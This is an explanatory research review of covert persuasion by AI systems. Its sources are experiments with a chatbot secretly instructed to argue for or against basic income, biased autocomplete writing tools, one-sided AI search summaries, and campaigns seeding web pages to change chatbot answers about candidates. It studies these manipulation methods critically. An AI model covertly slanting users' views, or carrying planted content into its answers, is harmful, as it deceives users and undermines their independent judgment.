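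However, people who encountered any covert arguments encountered nearly three on average, totaling around 150 words. If the effects had added up, the shift would have been about 0.25 SD, far above the interval. Length therefore explains the whole gap only if the effects of scattered mentions don't accumulate, because people forget the early ones or learn little from repetition.

The two treatments also required different amounts of thought. Someone asking for help with a household budget has no reason to dwell on a passing remark about cash payments and doesn't have to respond to it. Participants in the overt conversation discussed only basic income, and they had to take a position and hear it challenged. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that the overt conversation will change attitudes more if the arguments are good.

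Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, whereas people in the covert group might have come across their last argument weeks earlier. The table shows the covert effect among people who, shortly before the final survey, had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income.

| Most recent opening | Average shift (SD) | Number of people |
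| --- | --- | --- |
| Same day | 0.122 | 289 |
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 | 623 |
| Within 7 days | 0.059 | 1,834 |
| Everyone | 0.034 | 2,566 |

These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include people whose chatbot had an opening to argue but did not use it. Among people in the 24-hour group whose chatbot did use it, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. The groups depend on what people chose to talk about, and the researchers compared them only after seeing the main results, so the pattern is suggestive at best. It fits a covert effect that is modest at first and fades within days.

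The survey itself may have inflated the overt effect. Participants in the overt group answered three questions, heard a chatbot argue against their answers, and answered the same questions again minutes later, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. People in the covert group were very unlikely to have guessed, because they answered before any conversation about basic income in the survey.

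How long either effect lasts is unknown. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation about college tuition for undocumented immigrants moved people by 0.363 points on a 5-point scale immediately and by 0.206 points five weeks later. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would be about 0.20 SD after five weeks, several times the covert chatbot's effect at the end of the experiment.

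### A hidden slant on a topic people discussed

A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on the same service suggests that concealment was not the obstacle. In the third week, before the main experiment began, they secretly instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and assigned each of the 4,423 enrolled people to one of these versions. They then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot.

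The slanted chatbot moved views by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one, about five times the covert effect in the main experiment. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the following weeks. About nine weeks after the pilot ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Nobody told these participants that the chatbot had a side, so the pilot was as covert in intent as the main experiment. But in the pilot, people were paying attention to the subject on which the chatbot was slanted, because they were talking about it. Velez and colleagues therefore group the pilot with overt persuasion, and they use it to show that their kind of instruction can work. However, a company that wanted to influence people secretly could use the same method, waiting for users to raise a subject and then giving them one side of it.

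The researchers did not preregister the pilot, and the balanced account probably moved some people too. If so, 0.168 SD does not measure the effect of slanted talk compared with none. Most of the change came from two of the five questions. After talking to the slanted chatbot, people agreed less that heavy use harms young people's mental health and that scientists consider social media harmful. They were about as likely as the others to want a ban for children under 16, so the chatbot changed beliefs about harm without reliably changing support for a ban.

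### A restrained instruction

Velez and colleagues kept their covert chatbot gentle so that users would not become suspicious, and a more determined company could probably achieve a larger effect. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. They did not give the models persuasion training, which made chatbots more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and they did not feed biased sources into the web search. The chatbot also argued less firmly against basic income than for it, often conceding the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. The covert effect was 0.022 SD among supporters of basic income, who received arguments against the policy, and 0.057 SD among opponents, who received arguments for it.

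In a test before the launch, 1,000 people had one conversation each, and those who argued with a model about basic income changed their views much more than those who talked about something else. The difference was 0.56 SD for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD for Claude Sonnet 5, so weak models do not explain the main experiment's result. However, participants in the main experiment mostly used DeepSeek, the default, and only 28 percent ever switched to the more persuasive Claude during the eight weeks.

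Other features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Participants held about 65 conversations each, partly because the researchers paid them to, and the home page steered them towards economics. But they had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made some of them wary.

People noticed the persuasion even though this chatbot was gentle, and a less gentle one would be easier to notice. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, the covert group agreed more that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). They trusted it no less and sent about as many messages over the eight weeks, but participants were paid, which gave them a reason to stay that a real company's customers would not have.

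The overt conversation raised people's awareness of an attempt to persuade them by 1.55 SD, about twelve times as much as the covert chatbot did, and its effect on their views was about ten times as large. The covert chatbot was therefore nearly as noticeable as the overt one relative to how far it moved people's views. This comparison is rough because participants rated the covert chatbot after weeks of use and the overt one after a single conversation. Still, it provides no evidence that a company could scale up the covert version without users noticing.

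### The break-even point

The two measured effects can replace the invented numbers in the carbon tax example. Suppose that one company gives its chatbot a hidden instruction, and that another invites the same people to an open debate. If a share *q* of them accept, the average shift from the debates is *q* × 0.36. The two methods have equal effects when

*q* = 0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.094

If fewer than about 9.4 percent of people would have the overt conversation, the covert instruction moves the average further.

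Known response rates are much lower than this, including the 0.9 percent in the Wisconsin campaign that Wisconsin Public Radio covered. One texting company told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, but it also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred texts. Some voters presumably got several texts, which would explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues advertised to Meta users, offering them a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, also about 0.9 percent.

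At a response rate of 1 percent, the debates would move the average by 0.0036 SD, roughly a tenth of the covert effect. Although the paper's title reports "little effect", this comparison is the best evidence in the experiment for the claim about millions of inattentive people.

The result depends on several assumptions, however, and some of them matter a great deal.

| Assumption | Break-even response rate |
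| --- | --- |
| Both effects as measured | 9.4% |
| Covert effect at the top of its interval (0.069 SD) | 19% |
| Overt effect falls to 40 percent, while covert mentions continue | 24% |
| Only one person in five uses the covert chatbot | 1.9% |
| Covert effect is zero | 0% |

The second assumption about fading favours the covert method because a company can leave an instruction in place for years, whereas a debate happens once. Limited market share favours the debates. The 0.034 SD is an average over people who all used the service, so if a fifth of the population used the chatbot, the average effect across the whole population would be a fifth as large. The debates would then need a response rate of only 2 percent to match it.

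The 0.36 SD figure is also uncertain outside a survey. People who answer a campaign's text may send one line and leave. Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than paid participants. The covert figure also depended on paid use and extra economic prompts. Without them, the chatbot would have reached fewer people, and its average effect would presumably have been smaller.

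The experiment also pushed each person away from their own view. A company would normally push everyone the same way, and many of its users would already agree with it. Those users would have less room to move, though the arguments might make them surer of their opinion. Velez and colleagues did not test this.

The calculation also doesn't cover the case the pilot represents, in which people bring up politics themselves and get a slanted answer. Velez and colleagues think such conversations are too rare to matter much, and that the people who have them tend to be politically engaged and hard to sway. They cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, which put elections and voting at 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude, and politics, policy and social issues more broadly at 5.75 percent.

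But these figures are shares of conversations, and each person has many conversations. On the researchers' own service, only 0.74 percent of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterm elections. Participants averaged about 64 conversations each, so that still comes to about one election conversation for every two people.

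## Biased autocomplete in writing tools

When someone pauses while writing, autocomplete suggests the next words in grey text after the cursor. She can press the tab key to accept them or keep typing to make them vanish. If she is writing about a public issue and the tool leans one way, she sees one side's case worded as if it were her own. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes an experiment in which participants wrote about whether the death penalty should be illegal. When one typed "In my view", the tool suggested that it should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

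The covert chatbot's remarks about basic income were easy to ignore, but a writer has to either accept each autocomplete suggestion or type something else.

### The first experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that favoured one side and ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. Before each suggestion, the program inserted two hidden instructions to argue that side, one before the participant's text and another just before the latest sentence. Without the second instruction, the model tended to follow whatever opinion the writer had already expressed.

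People whose assistant suggested praise for social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in its favour, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the first group said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD. Both moved what people wrote by about 0.5 SD, so their effect on opinions was less than half their effect on writing.

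### Five more topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. The survey that followed mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose.

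On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. If answers were as spread out as in the basic income experiment, where 0.49 points was 0.36 SD, the shift was about a third of an SD. This is close to the effect of one overt conversation with a chatbot and about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert mentions. But everyone in this experiment wrote about the topic and gave an opinion soon afterwards, unlike the covert chatbot's users.

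In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, suggested text supporting the liberal position on some topics and the conservative position on others. The opinions of people who used it shifted towards its position, while those of unaided writers did not change.

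In the experiment on testing, roughly 30 percent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to refuse, comparing them with all the unaided writers is not a randomised test. Jakesch and colleagues had earlier found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. The refusers in the testing experiment therefore probably started further than average from the assistant's position, so the comparison would understate any shift.

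Few people noticed the slant. About three quarters of those given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. That wording slightly overstates how many missed the slant, since a one-sided suggestion can still be reasonable. In the 2023 experiment, about 30 percent of the people the assistant disagreed with said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 percent of those it agreed with.

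### Suggestions compared with a list

One group read the AI's arguments in a list instead of seeing them through autocomplete, and the interactive suggestions moved opinions more than the list did. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of that influence to people working the biased views into their own text.

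The comparison shows that the format matters, but not why. People saw the list once, before they started writing. The suggestions appeared one at a time, fitted to the sentence in progress, when the writer had paused and perhaps needed something to say. People may have read the suggestions more carefully than the list. An experiment could separate the effect of reading from that of writing by showing some people the same suggestions in the same places as another person's essay unfolds, without having them write anything.

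### What writers do with suggestions

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied the process directly by having 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then playing back each session and asking what the person had been thinking at each point. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

Several people said they lost their train of thought when a suggestion appeared. They began asking themselves whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen instead of what they thought about social media. Agreeing was easy, and one man who had planned to write mostly about the benefits accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another participant read the suggestions in full for the first four sentences, then started pressing tab before reaching the end. After accepting a sentence, people often reworded it or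 added an example from their own lives, but they usually kept its main idea. They felt in control throughout because they could always delete the sentence.

The logs are consistent with these accounts. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it, yet finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. They had a suggestion on the screen for around 110 seconds of a four-minute task. If unaided writers had used the same tool, their natural pauses would have kept suggestions on the screen for only 72 seconds.

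Suggestions also affected the text that people composed themselves. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the finished posts in that group, and people typed about half of that 14.5 percent in their own words. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing something original about it. Writers' own choice of topic probably explains some of that association, since autocomplete continues whatever they have begun. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did.

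A suggestion could still influence what a writer chose to write about, even if the writer rejected it. Two interviewees disliked the suggestions they saw and wrote rebuttals, so a biased tool may strengthen the opposite view for some writers.

### Why writing might change minds

New information is the simplest explanation for the shift and probably accounts for some of it. Jakesch and colleagues doubt it accounts for all of the shift, partly because people's posts favoured the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by good arguments should build up gradually. This evidence is weaker than the comparison with the list, because a post can favour the assistant's view immediately while its author's opinion changes later or not at all.

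Williams-Ceci described three other possibilities to Dolan, all of which depend on the act of writing. In cognitive dissonance, people who have written something they don't believe feel uncomfortable and change their opinion to relieve the discomfort. In self-perception, people infer what they think from what they have written, much as a reader would. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings its ideas to mind and makes the other side's harder to recall.

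*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) tested, without AI, whether writing against one's own view changes it. In 39 laboratories, 4,898 people wrote either a neutral essay or one that contradicted their own view. The researchers reminded some of the second group that taking part was voluntary and simply told the rest to write. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their views more, because they cannot blame the instruction. Those reminded and those told to write did not differ significantly, but both groups moved towards the position they had defended, compared with people who wrote a neutral essay.

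Writing in favour of a view can therefore shift opinion by itself, and the sense of choice that dissonance theory emphasises may matter little. Self-perception theory has a similar problem, since an essay written to order is poor evidence of what its author believes. Biased scanning does not require a sense of choice. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, caution that the result does not refute dissonance theory, because people given less choice still rated their freedom at the middle of the scale on average and may have felt some dissonance too.

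Unlike the people who wrote these essays, autocomplete users believe they are expressing their own opinion. Those who find the suggestions balanced have little inconsistency to feel uncomfortable about, which is further evidence against dissonance. Self-perception does not easily explain the attitude shift in people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions slanted the sentences they wrote themselves. Biased scanning explains it more easily, because reading and judging a suggestion may be enough to bring its ideas to mind. Biased scanning fits the results best so far, though Williams-Ceci stresses that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

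Peripheral cues may also contribute. Even when the 2023 assistant contradicted people, only 15 percent said it lacked knowledge or expertise. One participant whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed took its polished sentences as a sign that somebody had researched the subject.

### Warnings that did not help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

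Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised. The researchers had expected that pointing out the bias would make people harder to influence, because most people in the first experiment hadn't noticed it and similar warnings had worked against misinformation. But the experiment could have missed a partial benefit. Dividing 1,097 people among unaided, unwarned, warned and debriefed groups left fewer than 300 in each. If the shift was again about a third of an SD, a warning that halved it would have made a difference of only about 0.17 SD, which is easy to miss with groups of that size. Knowing people's earlier opinions would have made the test somewhat more sensitive.

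Warnings have worked against chatbots that argue openly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Some first read a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 60). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

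The contrast would make sense if the act of writing changes people's minds. A person talking to a chatbot can discount what it says or argue back. With autocomplete, the suggestion becomes her own sentence or prompts her to write one, and a warning about the tool gives her no obvious reason to distrust words she has chosen. But the warnings also differed, and no experiment has yet compared the same warning in a chat and in a writing tool.

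Knowing about a bias may also do little to make people correct it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults write a paragraph of political opinion and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices did not reliably change how often people edited the AI version (about 23 percent of the time without a notice) or how often they preferred it to their own paragraph. The researchers did not measure whether the writers' own opinions changed. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it.

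### From assigned essays to everyday writing

These experiments clearly involve hidden intent, but not clearly low attention or an absence of reasons. The suggestions gave reasons, such as the constitutional argument against the death penalty, and people spent much of their time reading and judging them, though they overlooked the slant. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who barely notice a message, such as the man writing an email in the opening example.

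The researchers also assigned the essay topics. People who write about the death penalty by choice probably hold firmer views and may be harder to persuade. Because the survey came soon after the essay, some people may have answered in line with what they had just written without changing their minds for long. The elaboration likelihood model gives some reason to expect opinion changes to last, since these writers thought about the arguments, but none of the autocomplete experiments measured opinions again later.

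The 2023 assistant was deliberately biased, and 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side. Ordinary tools can distort opinions without being instructed to, though not always in a consistent direction. Röttger and colleagues found that readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than the same writers' unaided ones. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), by contrast, heavy use of AI led to a 68.9 percent increase in the share of essays that took no side on whether money buys happiness. A company would probably have to build in a slant on purpose to push millions of people the same way on a chosen issue.

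The share of real autocomplete use that concerns public issues is unknown. The measured effect applies only to people who write about the issue, so if such writing is as rare as political talk with chatbots, a biased tool reaches far fewer people than use it. Suppose that 60 percent of adults use a biased tool and that one in fifty of them writes about the carbon tax in a given month. The tool then reaches 1.2 percent of adults. With an effect of 0.33 SD on those people, the average shift across all adults is about 0.004 SD before any of it fades, roughly an eighth of the covert chatbot's effect on its users.

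That figure doesn't count the people who read what the users write. When Röttger and colleagues showed political paragraphs to 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted ones moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human-written ones. A slanted post on a busy forum could have hundreds of readers, so a small effect on each might add up to more than the effect on its author.

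## AI summaries above search results

People who type a question into Google are usually looking for a web page. Since 2024, Google has often shown an "AI Overview" above the links. A language model writes this short answer from pages it has just retrieved. Searchers choose the subject but do not ask for the summary, and they see it before they open any page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite Google's figure of more than 2 billion users and suspect that many of them do not realise a machine wrote the answer.

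### How often people see a summary and stop there

The share of searches that produce a summary depends on who is searching, for what and when. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 18 percent of their searches produced one. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, put the share at 42 percent for American desktop users in January and February 2026. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran a sample of real queries in December 2025 and got summaries for 51.5 percent of them. The research firm SparkToro estimates the share at just over 20 percent, according to Search Engine Land.

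Questions produce summaries far more often than keywords do. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026, they got summaries for 64.7 percent of the questions and 9.5 percent of the other searches. They also found much fewer summaries on politically sensitive subjects, whereas Grossman and colleagues found them on 93.8 percent of political queries. The most likely reason for the difference is that trending political searches are often names and events in the news. Grossman and colleagues also found summaries on only 8.1 percent of trending searches. Someone who asks whether a carbon tax raises prices is therefore probably more likely to see a summary than someone who looks up a senator.

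Few people check the sources. In Chapekis and colleagues' data, people clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1 percent of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of pages with a summary and 15 percent of pages without one. This comparison does not prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google may show them mainly for questions that a short answer can settle.

Agarwal and Sen tested this by having Americans install a browser extension. For two weeks, it removed the summaries for 374 randomly chosen people and left Google unchanged for another 396. On searches that called for a summary, people who saw it clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for those who did not. About 72 percent of these searches ended without such a click when the summary was shown, compared with 54 percent when it was removed. People whose summaries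 had disappeared were just as satisfied with their searches, and hardly anyone noticed the change. Agarwal and Sen reported on the website ProMarket that links inside the summaries drew only about 8 percent of all clicks.

A summary therefore replaces some of the reading that might have shown people another side of an issue. But Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and satisfaction, so their experiment doesn't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

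### One side of a two-sided page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) used mock search result pages to measure opinions. They assigned each of 2,004 American adults to one of four debated health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page showed twelve results in random order, with four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. About a fifth of participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or middle of the page, that gave only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the text of the results, so by design they added no new information.

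After browsing the page, participants rated the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and a policy on it, on 6-point scales. The table shows how far a summary shifted these ratings towards the side it favored, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no summary.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
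| Intention to use it | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| View of the policy | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The two smallest figures are not reliably different from zero. The gap between 0.04 and 0.23 is not statistically reliable either (*p* = 0.097), so the results do not establish that only warnings, and not praise, affect policy views. The policies were restrictions, such as limits on raw milk sales, and the scores seem to be reversed so that a lower number means more support for restriction.

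An effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation is large for 100 words that add no information. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's 200-word messages had about the same effect, and they could include facts new to the reader. The topics differed, so the comparison is loose.

Summaries of benefits changed attitudes and intentions more among people who knew less about the topic, while summaries of harms changed attitudes about equally regardless of how much people knew. However, Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page, so reading a summary may have changed how well informed they felt.

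Trust in AI strengthened several effects. A summary of benefits reliably improved attitudes only among people who rated their general trust in AI above 3.43 out of 6. Summaries of harms also had larger effects on intentions and policy views among people with more trust.

Another experiment partly contradicts this. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people read AI search answers slanted for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. The slant strongly affected their opinions, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. People who had already encountered ranked-choice voting changed their opinions less, which fits the result for familiarity, but so did people who trusted AI more. People who believed more strongly that machines have good judgment changed their opinions more, so "trust in AI" may cover several attitudes with different effects.

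### Content and position

Xu and colleagues expected two biases to make a summary at the top of the page more influential. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives, and primacy is the tendency to remember best what came first.

The summary's position made a modest difference to attitudes. On the 6-point scale, attitudes averaged 3.43 with no summary, 3.74 with a summary of benefits in the middle of the page and 3.89 with it at the top. For summaries of harms, the averages were 3.17 in the middle and 2.92 at the top. A summary in the middle had between half and two thirds of the effect it had at the top. Moving it to the top increased the effect by 0.10 SD for benefits and 0.17 SD for harms, but only the increase for harms is reliable by itself. Position made no reliable difference to intentions or policy views.

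Switching the summary from benefits to harms changed attitudes by about 0.5 standard deviations, three to five times as much as moving it up the page. Content also mattered more than position in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), where a shopping chatbot sold far more sponsored books by actively persuading users than by listing those books first.

The mock page used by Xu and colleagues probably understates how much position matters in a real search, because participants were told to browse the page and its links didn't work. On Google, people can leave after the first paragraph. When Agarwal and Sen removed summaries from the top of the page, clicks to other sites rose from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Removing summaries from lower down made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Google chooses where to put each summary, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways.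 Still, a summary at the top may influence people more by ending their search before they open a page that contradicts it than by anchoring their judgment.

Ordinary search results can also shift opinions. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reviews research on the "search engine manipulation effect", in which viewpoints that appear prominently in the results sway people, often without their awareness and especially if they had no strong opinion before. Anyone who wanted to use this effect had to influence which pages ranked highest. With an AI summary, one company both chooses the sources and writes the text.

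### Reasons in short form

Xu and colleagues explain their results with the heuristic-systematic model, suggesting that people save effort by adopting the summary's view without much scrutiny. Their experiment does not test this explanation, since it varied neither the quality of the reasons nor how hard people thought. The summary in favour of raw milk gave reasons, such as the claim that the milk contains bacteria that help people digest lactose. A reader who thought better of raw milk because she believed this claim was responding to an argument, even if she never checked the claim.

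About three quarters of the people who were shown a summary said they had noticed and read it. People spent an average of 99 seconds on pages with a summary and 86 seconds on pages without one. Xu and colleagues found no reliable difference in reading time among their five groups, but if the four groups with a summary are combined, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. People seem to have read the summary in addition to the search results.

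The participants did not know that the researchers had ordered a one-sided summary. Similarly, people in the pilot by Velez and colleagues discussed social media with a secretly slanted chatbot.

The role of trust is some evidence that the summary acted as a cue, though trust also makes people more willing to accept unverified facts. Repetition may have contributed too, since anyone who read both the summary and the results saw one side's claims twice in different words, which is enough to produce an illusory truth effect.

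Xu and colleagues measured opinions once, immediately after people had seen the page, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts. By a rough calculation, a one-sided summary with an effect of 0.26 SD would have to reach about 13 percent of a population to shift its average opinion by 0.034 SD, as the covert chatbot did among its users. Few single issues are likely to draw that many searches in a month.

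Real summaries are also less one-sided than those in the experiment. Grossman and colleagues judged that 33.4 percent of Google's summaries on sensitive queries took a stance, compared with 5.6 percent of answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Taking a stance may be right, as in a warning that raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria. Summaries can also contain errors. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages contradicted 4.1 percent of them and did not seem to address another 7 percent.

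Accurate text can shift opinions too. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written history summaries changed people's social and political views, even though the facts were correct and the questions neutral. If different companies' summaries lean in different directions, some of this influence may cancel out across the population. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of 11,000 real queries, found that AI search systems differ sharply in the sources they cite and in how they frame the same question.

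### Changing what AI answers say

Early chatbots relied on text from their training, so a new web page could not affect their answers until the next model was trained. Current chatbots and search summaries draw on pages retrieved when somebody asks a question. Outsiders can therefore try to change an answer by publishing pages for the system to find, a practice known as generative engine optimisation or answer engine optimisation.

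The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times report from July, describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom voters should support, a chatbot had recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd used a tool called CampSight to find gaps in his online presence and published a question-and-answer page about himself. Afterwards, the chatbot favoured him.

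This example involves one candidate in a race with little else about it online, and AI answers vary even when nobody has changed anything. Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice and found that Google's summaries were less consistent than ordinary search results. A proper test would repeat each question many times before and after the change, and compare the answers with those about candidates who had changed nothing.

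The company Caucus AI found that text newly added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. It also found that three chatbots all quoted the slogan of Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, but its co-founder Meg Schwenzfeier told the New York Times that she did not know why they had picked up that slogan. Jordan Haines, whose team built CampSight, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them, but he has a tool to promote. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, told the New York Times that the models' unpredictability makes the process very hard to control. Grossman and colleagues likewise describe the effectiveness of these techniques as contested.

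Some consultants propose to go much further than editing a candidate's own website. 尧 (2026), in *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息* ("US candidates tailor campaign messages for AI models"), summarises documents that Reuters obtained. In one, the Texas firm Visigent offered to make chatbots present Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, as the best choice on key issues. It planned to create hundreds of policy pages that AI systems could easily read, buy space on websites they already cite, and keep revising the material until the chatbots' answers reflected his platform. Fees for such services range from hundreds of dollars a month to tens of thousands. Minogue's campaign did not comment, and the account does not show that it accepted the proposal.

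Other publishers hide their purpose from readers as well as from the AI. SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) reports that partisan websites posing as independent local newspapers were shaping chatbots' answers about important races. A voter who would recognise such a site may not notice its claims when a chatbot repeats them in neutral prose. In the terms of the sleeper effect, the discounting cue (the sign that a source is unreliable) is gone before the voter reads the message.

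These reports cover what chatbots answered, and none measured whether voters changed their minds. A wrong answer also does not prove that somebody planted it. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI answers to questions about the vote were inaccurate, and that some chatbots had invented candidates and scandals.

Answers may also be skewed by which publishers let AI systems read their sites. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's summaries were less likely to cite websites that block its AI crawler, the program that collects pages, and reputable publishers often block it. The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards were easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones. But Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery rated the sites cited in Google's summaries more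 credible, on average, than those on the first page of ordinary results.

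## Sponsored products in a shopping chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers use generative AI to research products, and that about 23 percent made a purchase with its help in December 2025. A company that sells advertising in these conversations could show the advertiser's product in a labelled box under the answer, move it to the top of a list, or have the chatbot recommend it.

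### Advertising in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive Sam Altman had once called advertising a "last resort". According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are shown to adults on the free version or the low-cost Go subscription, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported ads in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

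OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always labelled and visually separate from them. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. During the test, it kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model interprets the conversation and selects candidate ads, while a different system writes the reply.

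Some newer formats are harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, when the user has little else to look at. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announces tests of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored AI agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad. Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (2026) explains that OpenAI labels these conversations and keeps them separate from the original chat. 최's *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* ("ChatGPT ads go beyond banners to become conversational", 2026) reports that OpenAI is also introducing a feature that adapts an ad's wording to the conversation.

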